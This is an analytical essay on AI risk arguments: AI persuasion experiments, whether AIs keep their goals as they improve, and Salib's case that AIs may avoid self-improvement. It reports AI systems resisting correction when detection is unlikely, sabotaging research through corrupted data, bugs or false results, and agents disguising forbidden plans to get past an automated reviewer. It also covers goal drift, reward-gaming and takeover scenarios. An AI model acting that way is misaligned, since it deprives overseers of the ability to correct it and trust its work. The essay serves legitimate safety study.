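The AI systems shifted people's views by about 13 points. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

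The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it was only as persuasive as the coached ones, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across the groups and AI models in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones, and people mostly could not tell which were which.

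This result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human slowness is irrelevant to most tasks, because slowness made the difference between losing and drawing in these conversations. They could reply that Hackenburg and colleagues had disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters couldn't use prepared answers, and that each debater typed alone. A team with a file of good arguments might have done better.

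In the fourth experiment, each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased donations by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

None of this tests the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, which was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Changing your mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and people often give to charity because they want to. Their essay had already made this objection to an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats both predictions as false or soon to be false. That goes too far for now, but the persuasion results count against the underlying belief that trained people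 are already near the limit of how persuasive anyone can be.

Narayanan and Kapoor could keep their thesis even if both predictions failed. In a general guide to the thesis on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they write that its core is a causal account of how AI and society interact, rather than any specific effect AI might have. The guide isn't a reply to the 2026 results. They also wrote, however, that controlling AI would be much easier "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". If that concern is well founded, their optimism about control loses some of its support.

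### From skill to control

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. An AI would have to keep talking to people to have lasting influence, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

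A persuasive AI would also have to get people to listen. The people in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. Tadepalli argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. Covert influence is hard to detect, so this isn't conclusive. But Hackenburg and colleagues plausibly explain the lack of visible effects by suggesting that influence over the public may depend more on how many people a message reaches than on how convincing it is.

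A short exchange of arguments is also only a small part of persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, includes deception, building relationships and shaping what large groups believe. A system that beats a professional canvasser by text might still be less persuasive than Bill Clinton in person, one of Linch's examples of peak human ability. On the other hand, Hackenburg and colleagues told their systems to persuade mainly by providing information, whereas a system with bad goals could lie, threaten or bribe people, and could focus on one engineer with access to the right computer.

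The need for physical skill is a further obstacle. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant help with laboratory biology. The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit, and newer models may do better. But it suggests that good instructions may not be enough for an AI that has recruited willing but untrained people. The AI would probably have to recruit skilled people, who are rarer and more likely to understand what they are making.

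These experiments show that AI can beat experts at a skill that matters for gaining power, even when the experts have trained hard and have money at stake. But nobody in the experiments tried to stop the AI. To hold decisive power, an AI would have to keep its computers, money and helpers while governments, companies and other AI systems tried to take them away, and no experiment has come close to that.

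Still, none of these objections sets a fixed limit on what AI could do. Chaos limits how far ahead AI can plan, the need for experiments slows research, and human workers can refuse to cooperate, but each of these constraints weakens as AI systems become more numerous and people rely on them more. The philosopher Dan Williams, who has some sympathy with the sceptics, takes a similar view in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He says the sceptics' arguments in general show at most that superintelligence will be more uneven and less powerful than its believers expect, and that change will come more slowly.

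## Would an AI keep the same goals as it improved?

An AI that planned ahead would usually have a reason to keep its goals as it improved, but it might not be able to. Newer language models hold on to an assigned goal better than older ones did, but it isn't clear that any of them has lasting goals of its own.

Defenders of the goal-stability link use the same argument for both of its parts, survival through improvement and resistance to correction.

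### Judging future goals by present ones

Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with Gandhi. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He doesn't want anyone to be murdered, and he knows the pill would probably make him a murderer, so he refuses. He makes this decision with his current values, so the fact that he might be content as a murderer doesn't count in the pill's favour.

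Omohundro's chess robot faces a similar choice if its engineers want it to care about draughts as well as chess. Suppose the robot expects to play 1,000 more games, and that after the change it would divide them equally between chess and draughts. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Value by the present goal (games of chess) | Value by the new goal (games of either kind) |
|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps its goal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
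| The robot accepts the change | 500 | 1,000 |

The robot has to judge the change by its current goal. The change is harmful by that goal because it means 500 fewer games, even though it does no harm by the new one.

Resistance can be risky too. If the engineers scrap any robot they catch resisting, a robot that is caught will play no more chess. Resisting is then worthwhile only if the engineers have less than a 50% chance of noticing. So a weak system would often accept a change, but might refuse the same change later, when it had become better at hiding its resistance.

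Bostrom expects almost all intelligent agents to share some intermediate goals. One is to keep the same final goals, because an agent is more likely to reach a goal if it is still trying to reach it later. According to a summary by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, his general rule is that agents will probably seek whatever helps with almost any final goal in a wide range of environments.

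### What the argument assumes

The argument applies only to a system with goals about what happens in the future. A system might instead follow a rule about its current conduct, such as answering the present question honestly. If a later version lied, the current system wouldn't have broken its rule, so it would have no reason to prevent the change.

Whether a system would resist correction also depends on what its goal is. If its goal was for its developers to get what they want, including the chance to correct their mistakes, accepting a correction would serve that goal, so the argument gives no reason to expect the system to resist.

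To keep its goals, the system must also foresee what a change will do. Gandhi knows what the pill does, but an AI facing another round of training may not know how the training will change it, since even its developers often can't predict that. It could accept what looks like a harmless gain in skill and end up with different goals.

### A reason to keep goals isn't enough

People often lose goals they had good reason to keep. A student determined never to care about money may care about it a great deal at fifty, without ever having decided to change.

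A language model has little control over its goals during training. An algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside it, and the model can influence those adjustments only through its behaviour. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) note in *Technical Report*, a study of goal drift, that some models have acted, without any instruction to do so, to avoid having their preferences changed. But a model that doesn't know how its own numbers produce its goals can't protect those goals directly.

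An AI might gain that knowledge as it improved. Its goals would therefore be most at risk in the early rounds, when it could already help to change itself but couldn't yet predict the results. (That uncertainty might also make it reluctant to build a successor.)

### Does almost any goal give a reason to preserve it?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow criticises Bostrom's general claim in *Instrumental Divergence*. He uses decision theory to work out which choices a superintelligent machine with randomly selected desires would tend to make. He finds no general tendency to self-improve or acquire resources, both of which are on Bostrom's list, but he does find tendencies to preserve desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open. Gallow concludes that these tendencies support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. His paper is therefore a serious objection to Bostrom's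 overall case, but it supports the claim that an AI would tend to keep its goals.

Nathaniel Sharadin objects to a more basic step in Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. On one account, an action promotes a goal by making success more likely, and on another, promotion depends on how well the action fits the goal. Sharadin argues that accepting either account undermines Bostrom's worrying conclusions.

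Both critics discuss what follows for agents with almost any goal. The Gandhi example makes a much narrower claim, about one agent who has a particular goal and can see that a particular change would defeat it. The goals of real AI systems also depend on training rather than chance, and training might produce goals that are much more or much less likely to resist change than randomly chosen ones. Predicting whether an AI will behave like Gandhi therefore requires finding out what its goals are.

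### Goals that stop making sense

In 2011 the researcher Peter de Blanc described how an agent could lose its goal simply by learning. The goal may refer to things in the agent's model of the world, and if the agent replaces that model with a better one, the new model may not contain those things. He called this an *ontological crisis*.

A medieval doctor might want to balance his patients' humours, the four fluids then thought to govern health. If he learns modern medicine, he will find that there are no humours to balance. He will probably aim at health instead, because he wanted health all along. But if balancing the humours had been his final goal, he couldn't work out from that goal which modern quantity to aim at instead.

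A defender can reply that most goals would survive better than this. Physics changed a lot in the twentieth century, but people still wanted food, money and company. An AI that wanted more computers could still recognise a computer after learning better physics.

This reply works for familiar situations. But an AI whose goal is to keep as many people alive as possible might one day be able to copy a human brain in software, and its goal might not settle whether the copy counts as a person. Either answer would fit every case it had met before. Its reason to preserve the goal wouldn't help, because there would be no single correct version to preserve. De Blanc argued that such agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving cases like this. Without one, an AI's goals could change most when it became powerful enough to create new kinds of things.

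### Could a better reasoner reject its goals?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will surpass people in almost every field is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to reason about ethics, while the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about skill at achieving whatever goal a system has. A system with general intelligence could ask whether its goals were worth pursuing and might give up the bad ones.

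The usual reply is that a system can be good at ethical reasoning without acting on it. A fraudster might write an excellent essay on honesty, and Gandhi could understand a murderer's reasons without wanting to kill anyone. Skill at achieving goals might also be enough to make a system dangerous, even if it never thought about ethics.

People sometimes change their deepest aims after reflection, so Müller and Cannon are right that a capable reasoner could revise its goals. But to do so for ethical reasons, it would already have to care somewhat about what ethics requires. Developers try to train today's models to care about this, or at least to behave as if they did. The objection is therefore more convincing for systems whose training has partly worked than for systems with no such concern, which are the kind people worry about most.

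### Do language models have coherent preferences?

A trained network may have no coherent goals to preserve in the first place. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such goals by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Mazeika and colleagues then tried to give each outcome a *utility*, a number that predicts the model's choices. In their statistical model, the chance of choosing outcome x over outcome y is:

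P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ measures how much that utility varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and σ is 1 for both, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

Utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would form such a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the rate was below 1% for the largest models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

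Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models had a stronger tendency to rank such a future low when the original preference was strong. This resembles Gandhi's attitude to the pill. But the models were only stating a preference, and Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. The models might be repeating an attitude common in human writing.

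#### Do these preferences affect behaviour?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) reproduced the coherent rankings in seven models. On average, utilities calculated from some of a model's choices correctly predicted 94% of its other choices. They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. A panel of other language models compared pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

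| Entry in question | Compared with | How often the panel preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Written for an outcome the model ranked high | Written for an outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Written after an appeal to try hard | Written without the appeal | 76.8% |
| Written after the prompt called the model "world-class" | Written after it called the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Written for a harmful outcome | Written with no outcome on offer | 40.5% |

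The models were able to write better, because a direct appeal improved their work. But an outcome they ranked highly had no reliable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. This is good evidence that the rankings aren't general motives. It is weaker evidence against goal preservation, because resisting a change is itself a choice between outcomes, and the rankings do predict choices. The harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the work, so a model's behaviour can depend on what its work will lead to, perhaps when training has specifically discouraged that kind of outcome.

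#### Do they depend on the setting?

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models made similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad order of preferences stayed the same, but the rate at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of 2.47. A model that treated ten lives in one country as equal to one life in another might put the figure at about four or 25 when writing a different kind of text. Choices about harm, fairness between groups and the model's own survival were among the most sensitive to the kind of text.

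When the models ranked countries, the setting made a significant difference in 33 of 60 comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in only 15 of 60 for the smallest model, which had 8 billion parameters. More capable models may therefore be more consistent within one setting but less consistent between settings.

The way a question is asked can also affect a model's answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that forcing a model to choose between two options can produce results that depend heavily on the wording and don't generalise well. Even numerical answers may be inconsistent. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a mug and $20 for a pen, it should also estimate that the person would pay $10 to swap the pen for the mug. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single utility function can faithfully summarise such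 answers. However, these answers were about a person's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about the model's own.

Omohundro expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions, so the inconsistencies in current models' preferences might be temporary. But a model whose preferences vary with the setting can become consistent in several ways, and its present preferences don't determine which, so it would have to settle on goals before it could preserve them.

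### Consistent errors and random ones

If advanced AI fails mostly at random, the picture of a system steadily pursuing a bad goal may be wrong even if its preferences look coherent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same problem many times, usually at least 30, and dividing their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that it repeats on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Hägele and colleagues define *incoherence* as the share of total error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, and one whose errors are entirely random has an incoherence of 1.

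Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was also true between longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size. The researchers expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents, and think it is less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal.

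Their measure is a share, though, so it can rise while behaviour becomes more reliable, as in this invented example:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Larger model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The larger model is more incoherent by this measure, but its answers vary half as much. Something similar happened when Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a curve. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster.

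Random errors also differ from unstable goals. A chess player who sometimes blunders still wants to win, and checking each move would make the blunders rarer. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from the same model, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten answers left about a tenth of the variance. They point out that this is often impossible in the real world because an AI can't take back an action and try again.

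More importantly, their tasks had known right answers, and they don't think training had rewarded the models for anything other than giving those answers. They accept that if developers reward the wrong behaviour, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. Their results are therefore a reason to doubt that capable systems will develop consistent bad goals by accident, but are much weaker evidence about bad goals that training has rewarded.

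### How long does an assigned goal last?

Arike and colleagues put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model to pursue a goal, such as making a profit or reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. They then used news articles and emails to press the model towards the opposite goal, without telling it to switch. A model that put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without this pressure and 60% with it had a drift score of 0.2.

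When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those with the emissions goal. Telling the models to ignore everything else reduced drift substantially. Without that instruction, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal, so capability alone didn't prevent drift.

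In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit for a while so that they could reduce emissions later. This imitates one way an AI's goals might change, when something it pursued as a means becomes an end in itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to the original goal almost perfectly, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit. The other three models drifted considerably, GPT-4o mini after only 16 rounds. They more often failed to sell their old shares than bought the wrong kind of new ones.

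Forgetting doesn't seem to have been the main cause. When Arike and colleagues replaced the record of the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the models mostly drifted much less. When the researchers kept the record but replaced the models' own replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests, though not conclusively, that the models kept buying profitable shares because they were copying the pattern of their earlier actions, not because they had come to value profit.

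Newer models do much better on the basic test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran it for 30 rounds with the profit goal, and every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift. But when newer models took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient. In a second simulation, about ordering patients in an emergency room, most models recovered well after a similar handover, so the effect depends on the task.

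When a laboratory has each new model take over its predecessor's unfinished work, the new model could pick up a change of goal from the record of that work, even if nothing in its own training encouraged the change.

Menon and colleagues also changed the assigned goal partway through a simulation. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old one. They may have been resisting correction or merely copying their earlier actions, and we can't tell which from their investments alone. The version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched to the new goal, which makes deliberate resistance less likely.

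### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Other experiments come closer to self-improvement, because the models can change the instructions that guide them. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models write and repeatedly revise their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. In 54 runs, the models could test each draft, adopt it or end the run. Both Claude models always ended their runs themselves, usually early, but GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions.

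Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing as stated values in the prompts, even after more than 100 revisions, although the wording changed. That seems to support goal stability, but Stroganov measured what the prompts said, not how the models behaved. The underlying network also stayed the same. If its training made it likely to write about honesty, it could write honesty into every new version, even if an earlier one had dropped it. A new round of training might remove that tendency.

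Giving a model values to start with is a stricter test. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had Claude Opus 5 improve programs over 15 sessions with different short statements of values. One set called for bold changes, and the opposite set called for caution. When the values stayed fixed, the bold set produced better programs on average than no values, and the cautious set produced worse ones.

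In the main runs, the researchers' software restored the original values before every session. When they let the agents revise their values instead, the differences in performance shrank. Agents given the best values lost some of their advantage, and those given the worst did better. One explanation is that the agents' values moved away from the ones they were given and became more alike. But Liang and colleagues reported the smaller differences as a result about performance, and agents could perform similarly without having similar values.

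### From today's models to later ones

In all these experiments on drift and self-revision, the researchers either wrote the goals or values in text the model could read or let the model write them. None of them retrained a model to make it more capable and then checked whether its old goals had survived. The results are therefore better evidence of how well a model follows written goals than of whether goals from training would last.

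Following a written goal through a long task is largely a skill, and newer models are better at it. Later ones will probably be better still, which would weaken the objection that AI loses track of what it is doing. Menon and colleagues note that this could be bad news, because a model's tendency to lose track currently limits any attempt to deceive people over a long task. A model without that weakness might also be harder to correct.

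If a model accepts correction today, that is little evidence that a more powerful one would. The model might accept a change because its goals are harmless and give it no reason to resist, or because its goals are bad but it couldn't resist successfully. The chess robot would also accept changes while its engineers were likely to catch it resisting.

Goals might also last without any AI trying to protect them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar preferences, even when different companies had made them, and suggested overlapping training data as a cause. If that is right, a laboratory that trained each generation on similar data could reproduce the same preferences, including unwanted ones. A new training method could also change those preferences, whatever the older models would have chosen. But if AI systems take over the choice of training data and methods,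 they will gain a way to protect their goals that today's models mostly lack.

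## Would an AI improve itself if it could not be sure of its successor's goals?

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI often would not. People fear that an AI more capable than they are will have different goals and push them aside, and Salib points out that an AI about to build a more capable AI should fear the same thing. Omohundro's chess robot has reasons both to improve itself and to keep its goal, but it could lose that goal by building a better successor. If Salib is right, the self-improvement and goal-stability steps are in tension.

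The economist Joshua Gans had made a similar case with formal models. He assumed that an AI could improve only by building narrower systems specialised in gaining power, and that it couldn't align them. Salib makes neither assumption.

### Copying a goal

Even if an AI copied its own goal into its successor, the two might still come into conflict. Salib gives the example of an AI whose developers rewarded it for making paper clips. Suppose the reward rule gives the AI credit only for clips it makes itself, and the AI copies that rule into a more capable successor. The two systems would then compete for the same steel, and the successor would be better at competing.

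The AI could instead tie both systems to a single shared reward. But training doesn't reliably produce a system that pursues its reward. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests. There were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns to pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training.

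In Salib's example, the first AI has come to value bending metal into the shape of a clip. A successor trained on the same reward discovers that casting clips is more efficient, and comes to value casting. The successor makes more clips, but the first AI never valued the clips themselves, and the successor would use up metal that the first AI wanted to bend.

To pass on its real goal, the first AI would have to understand how its own network produces that goal, which human researchers can't yet do.

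### How sure would it have to be?

Suppose an AI has a 0.3 chance of achieving its current goal if it stays as it is. If it improves itself, the chance is 0.8 if the goal survives and 0 if the goal changes. Let q be the probability that the goal survives. Improving then gives the AI a chance of 0.8q, which is better than 0.3 only if q is above 0.375.

The threshold depends heavily on what the AI can expect without improving. (All these numbers are invented.)

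| Situation | Chance without improving | Chance if the goal survives | Chance if the goal changes | Lowest q that justifies improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 37.5% |
| The successor's new goal partly overlaps with the old one | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16.7% |
| Developers are about to shut the AI down | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0 | 6.3% |
| The AI is already doing well | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 87.5% |

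So an AI with good prospects should be very cautious, while one with little to lose should accept almost any gamble. Salib observes that developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. He offers this as a reason for AI systems to obstruct human research, but it also gives a system facing replacement a reason to build a successor whose goals it can't be sure of.

The case for caution is much stronger over many rounds of improvement. If the goal has a 95% chance of surviving each round, it has only about a 36% chance of surviving twenty. An AI that needed all twenty rounds to get from 0.3 to 0.8 should therefore not start, even though a single round looks safe. Later versions might become better at passing on their goals, which would reduce the risk. But an intelligence explosion needs many rounds, so Salib's argument is a stronger objection to an explosion than to any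 single improvement.

### Can an AI prove that its successor is safe?

The AI wouldn't have to take a risk if it could prove that its successor would serve its goals. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. A theorem of mathematical logic is an obstacle to the most straightforward design.

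Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms.

1. The successor will act only after proving that its action is safe.
2. The first agent can't check those proofs in advance, because it can't predict what a cleverer successor will decide to do.
3. So it has to prove something general: whenever the successor proves that an action is safe, the action really is safe.
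4. The two agents share their axioms, so the first agent would have to prove that its own proofs of safety are always right.

Löb's theorem (1955) makes the last step impossible. According to the theorem, a system of axioms can prove the sentence "if this system proves X, then X is true" only if it can also prove X. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

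A system that could prove that all its theorems are true could prove the statement "if 0 = 1 is provable in this system, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1. So only an inconsistent system can prove that all its theorems are true.

The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a suitably stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But then each generation could prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of what an intelligence explosion requires. Rewriting its own code wouldn't help either. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that an agent that does this can't even verify the reasoning it used before the change.

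Later researchers have avoided parts of the problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and proposes two that don't. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces certainty with a weaker requirement, that a system approximately trust its successor over a limited period.

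Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They consider an agent that chooses its whole plan of action at once by comparing the expected value of every possible plan. They assume that results depend only on how the agent behaves, not on what led it to behave that way. The agent could therefore get the same result without modifying itself, by doing whatever it would have done after the modification. So it never strictly prefers a plan that includes modifying itself.

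This proof avoids Löb's theorem, but it assumes an agent that can already compare every possible plan. Such an agent has nothing to gain from becoming cleverer, so the proof leaves out the main reason an AI would have for building a successor. Demski and colleagues are also dissatisfied with it, because a realistic agent has to do new thinking as each situation arises. They offer a second theorem for agents that choose one action at a time, but say it relies on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

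None of this should make much difference to the AI in the worked example, which needed only 37.5% confidence. People accept surgery without proof that it will succeed. Löb's theorem would stop an AI that required proof, but today's language models don't require it, and their successors probably won't either. The unpredictable effects of training are a much better reason for an AI to hold back from improving itself.

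### Upgrades that leave the goal alone

Salib also posted a shorter version of his paper on the AI Alignment Forum, where several readers objected that many improvements carry little risk. An AI could move to faster chips, connect itself to a search engine, learn more about the world or train narrow systems for particular jobs. It could also run extra copies of itself and delete each one after its task, before its goals had time to diverge.

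Salib agrees that some upgrades are safer, but thinks they are less likely to transform what the system can do. He also doubts that they are completely safe. For example, someone whose brain ran thousands of times faster would find conversation with ordinary people unbearably slow, and might soon want different things. And if an AI's goal is that *it* should bend as much metal as possible, every copy of it would be a rival for the metal.

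The readers' objection is still strong. In the growth models of AI research, much of the acceleration comes from running more AI researchers on the same computers. An AI that found a way to run an unchanged network with less computing power could get that benefit without changing its goals. Salib's argument applies better to the other source of acceleration, more capable models, because making those usually requires new training.

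Safe upgrades also make risky ones less attractive. If better hardware and tools raised the AI's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5, it would need to be at least 62.5% confident that its goal would survive a redesign before accepting one that offered a 0.8 chance.

Another reader proposed that the AI change itself in small steps and keep backups, so it could undo a change that went wrong. Salib replied that a version with new goals wouldn't want to restore the old ones. The AI could leave an unchanged copy of itself in charge of the backups, but that copy would have to judge whether a more capable system still shared its goals, which is the same problem people face in judging AI.

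### Could it solve alignment first?

An AI that knew how to align a successor could improve itself without risking that the successor would have the wrong goals, but Salib thinks it would probably have to wait a long time to learn how. He expects AI to gain three abilities in order of difficulty: recognizing that a more capable AI might be dangerous, improving on the best AI, and solving alignment. Most people can understand the danger, very few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Also, a capable AI with the right goals is only one of many possible capable AIs, so a researcher looking for it will probably find ways to build the others first.

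Salib therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a while at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have a chance to solve alignment before AI did. He adds that it would also be good news if alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, because people can already improve AI and should soon be able to align it.

But the pause might be short if thousands of fast copies of the AI worked on alignment. Salib partly accepts this. He says people could waste their opportunity by letting millions of human-level systems coordinate freely, since together they might amount to a superintelligence.

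### Rivals

Even a cautious AI might improve itself if it expected a rival to do so. Salib thinks AI systems could avoid such a race more easily than people can. They might be able to show each other their code, identical copies could predict each other's choices, and at first there would be very few of them.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, works out when a race makes sense. The players are companies or countries, but the same reasoning would apply to two AI systems. Each player gains 1 by starting recursive self-improvement, and each start does expected damage r to both players.

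| Expected damage from each start (r) | If both start, each gets | What each player should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.5 | Start, and both gain |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | Start whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did |
| 1.5 | −2 | Hold back whatever the other does |

The middle row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the last row, the risk is so high that even a selfish player who expects its rival to start should hold back.

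The last row changes if a second start adds no further danger, perhaps because self-improvement is either fatal whoever starts it or not fatal at all. With r at 1.5, each player should then hold back if the other does, but start if the other starts, since holding back would no longer reduce the danger. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but there is little point in giving up candles if the neighbour will light some anyway. Whether the players race then depends on what each expects the other to do, so a credible promise to hold back could prevent a race.

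### People still decide

Salib's argument is about an AI that has goals and knows it has them. A system without stable goals doesn't have the same reason to avoid improving itself, and the experiments on preferences and effort suggest that current language models may be closer to this kind of system. Salib warns that people might use narrow AI with no awareness of its own goals to improve AI. He calls this a serious danger but doesn't count it as self-improvement. Much of the AI research that laboratories are now automating may fall under this exception.

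People also decide whether to train the next model, and AI mostly assists them. An AI that objected would have to refuse to help or secretly obstruct the work. Salib suggests that it might corrupt data, add bugs to code or produce false results that mislead researchers. He thinks this could save humanity from building a superintelligence, but safety would then depend on sabotage by an AI that its developers couldn't trust.

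The conflict between self-improvement and goal stability therefore matters most for a future AI that has lasting goals of its own and controls its own development. Until such an AI exists, a laboratory can keep building more capable systems even if the current one has reason to object. The pause that Salib predicts would require people to cooperate, but he expects them to keep pushing ahead.

### Can AI align its successors?

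AI labs increasingly hope to use AI to align the next AI. If this works, it would help people control new models. It would also weaken Salib's argument, because an AI with bad goals could use the same skills to pass those goals on to its successor.

Early results are impressive on problems that researchers know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers also proposed methods for seven of the ten, and the best AI method beat the best human one for all seven. The comparison was uneven, though, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts.

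Chen and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet produced training data that brought the early Opus's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker model can improve the behaviour of a stronger one. But people had chosen the ten behaviours and the test, and Sonnet was working directly to raise the score on it. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a successor would probably go through.

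The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that agents proposed in the main experiments. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer, though none of these reached the top three. An AI that tried harder to avoid detection might do better.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried about honest mistakes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to judge whether the next is safe. They argue that the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if no system is secretly working against its developers.

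Their main reason is that much alignment research has no clear test of success. Developers can't safely test a powerful AI by putting it in a position to do enormous harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer about the real system. People are often bad at such judgements. If developers train AI researchers on human approval, any remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice.

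Combining the results is difficult too. As a made-up example, suppose ten studies all conclude that a new model is safe, and each had a 20% chance of missing a real problem. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten missed it would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that hides the problem, the chance that they all missed it is at least 5%. AIs doing this research are especially likely to share such a mistake if they had the same training.

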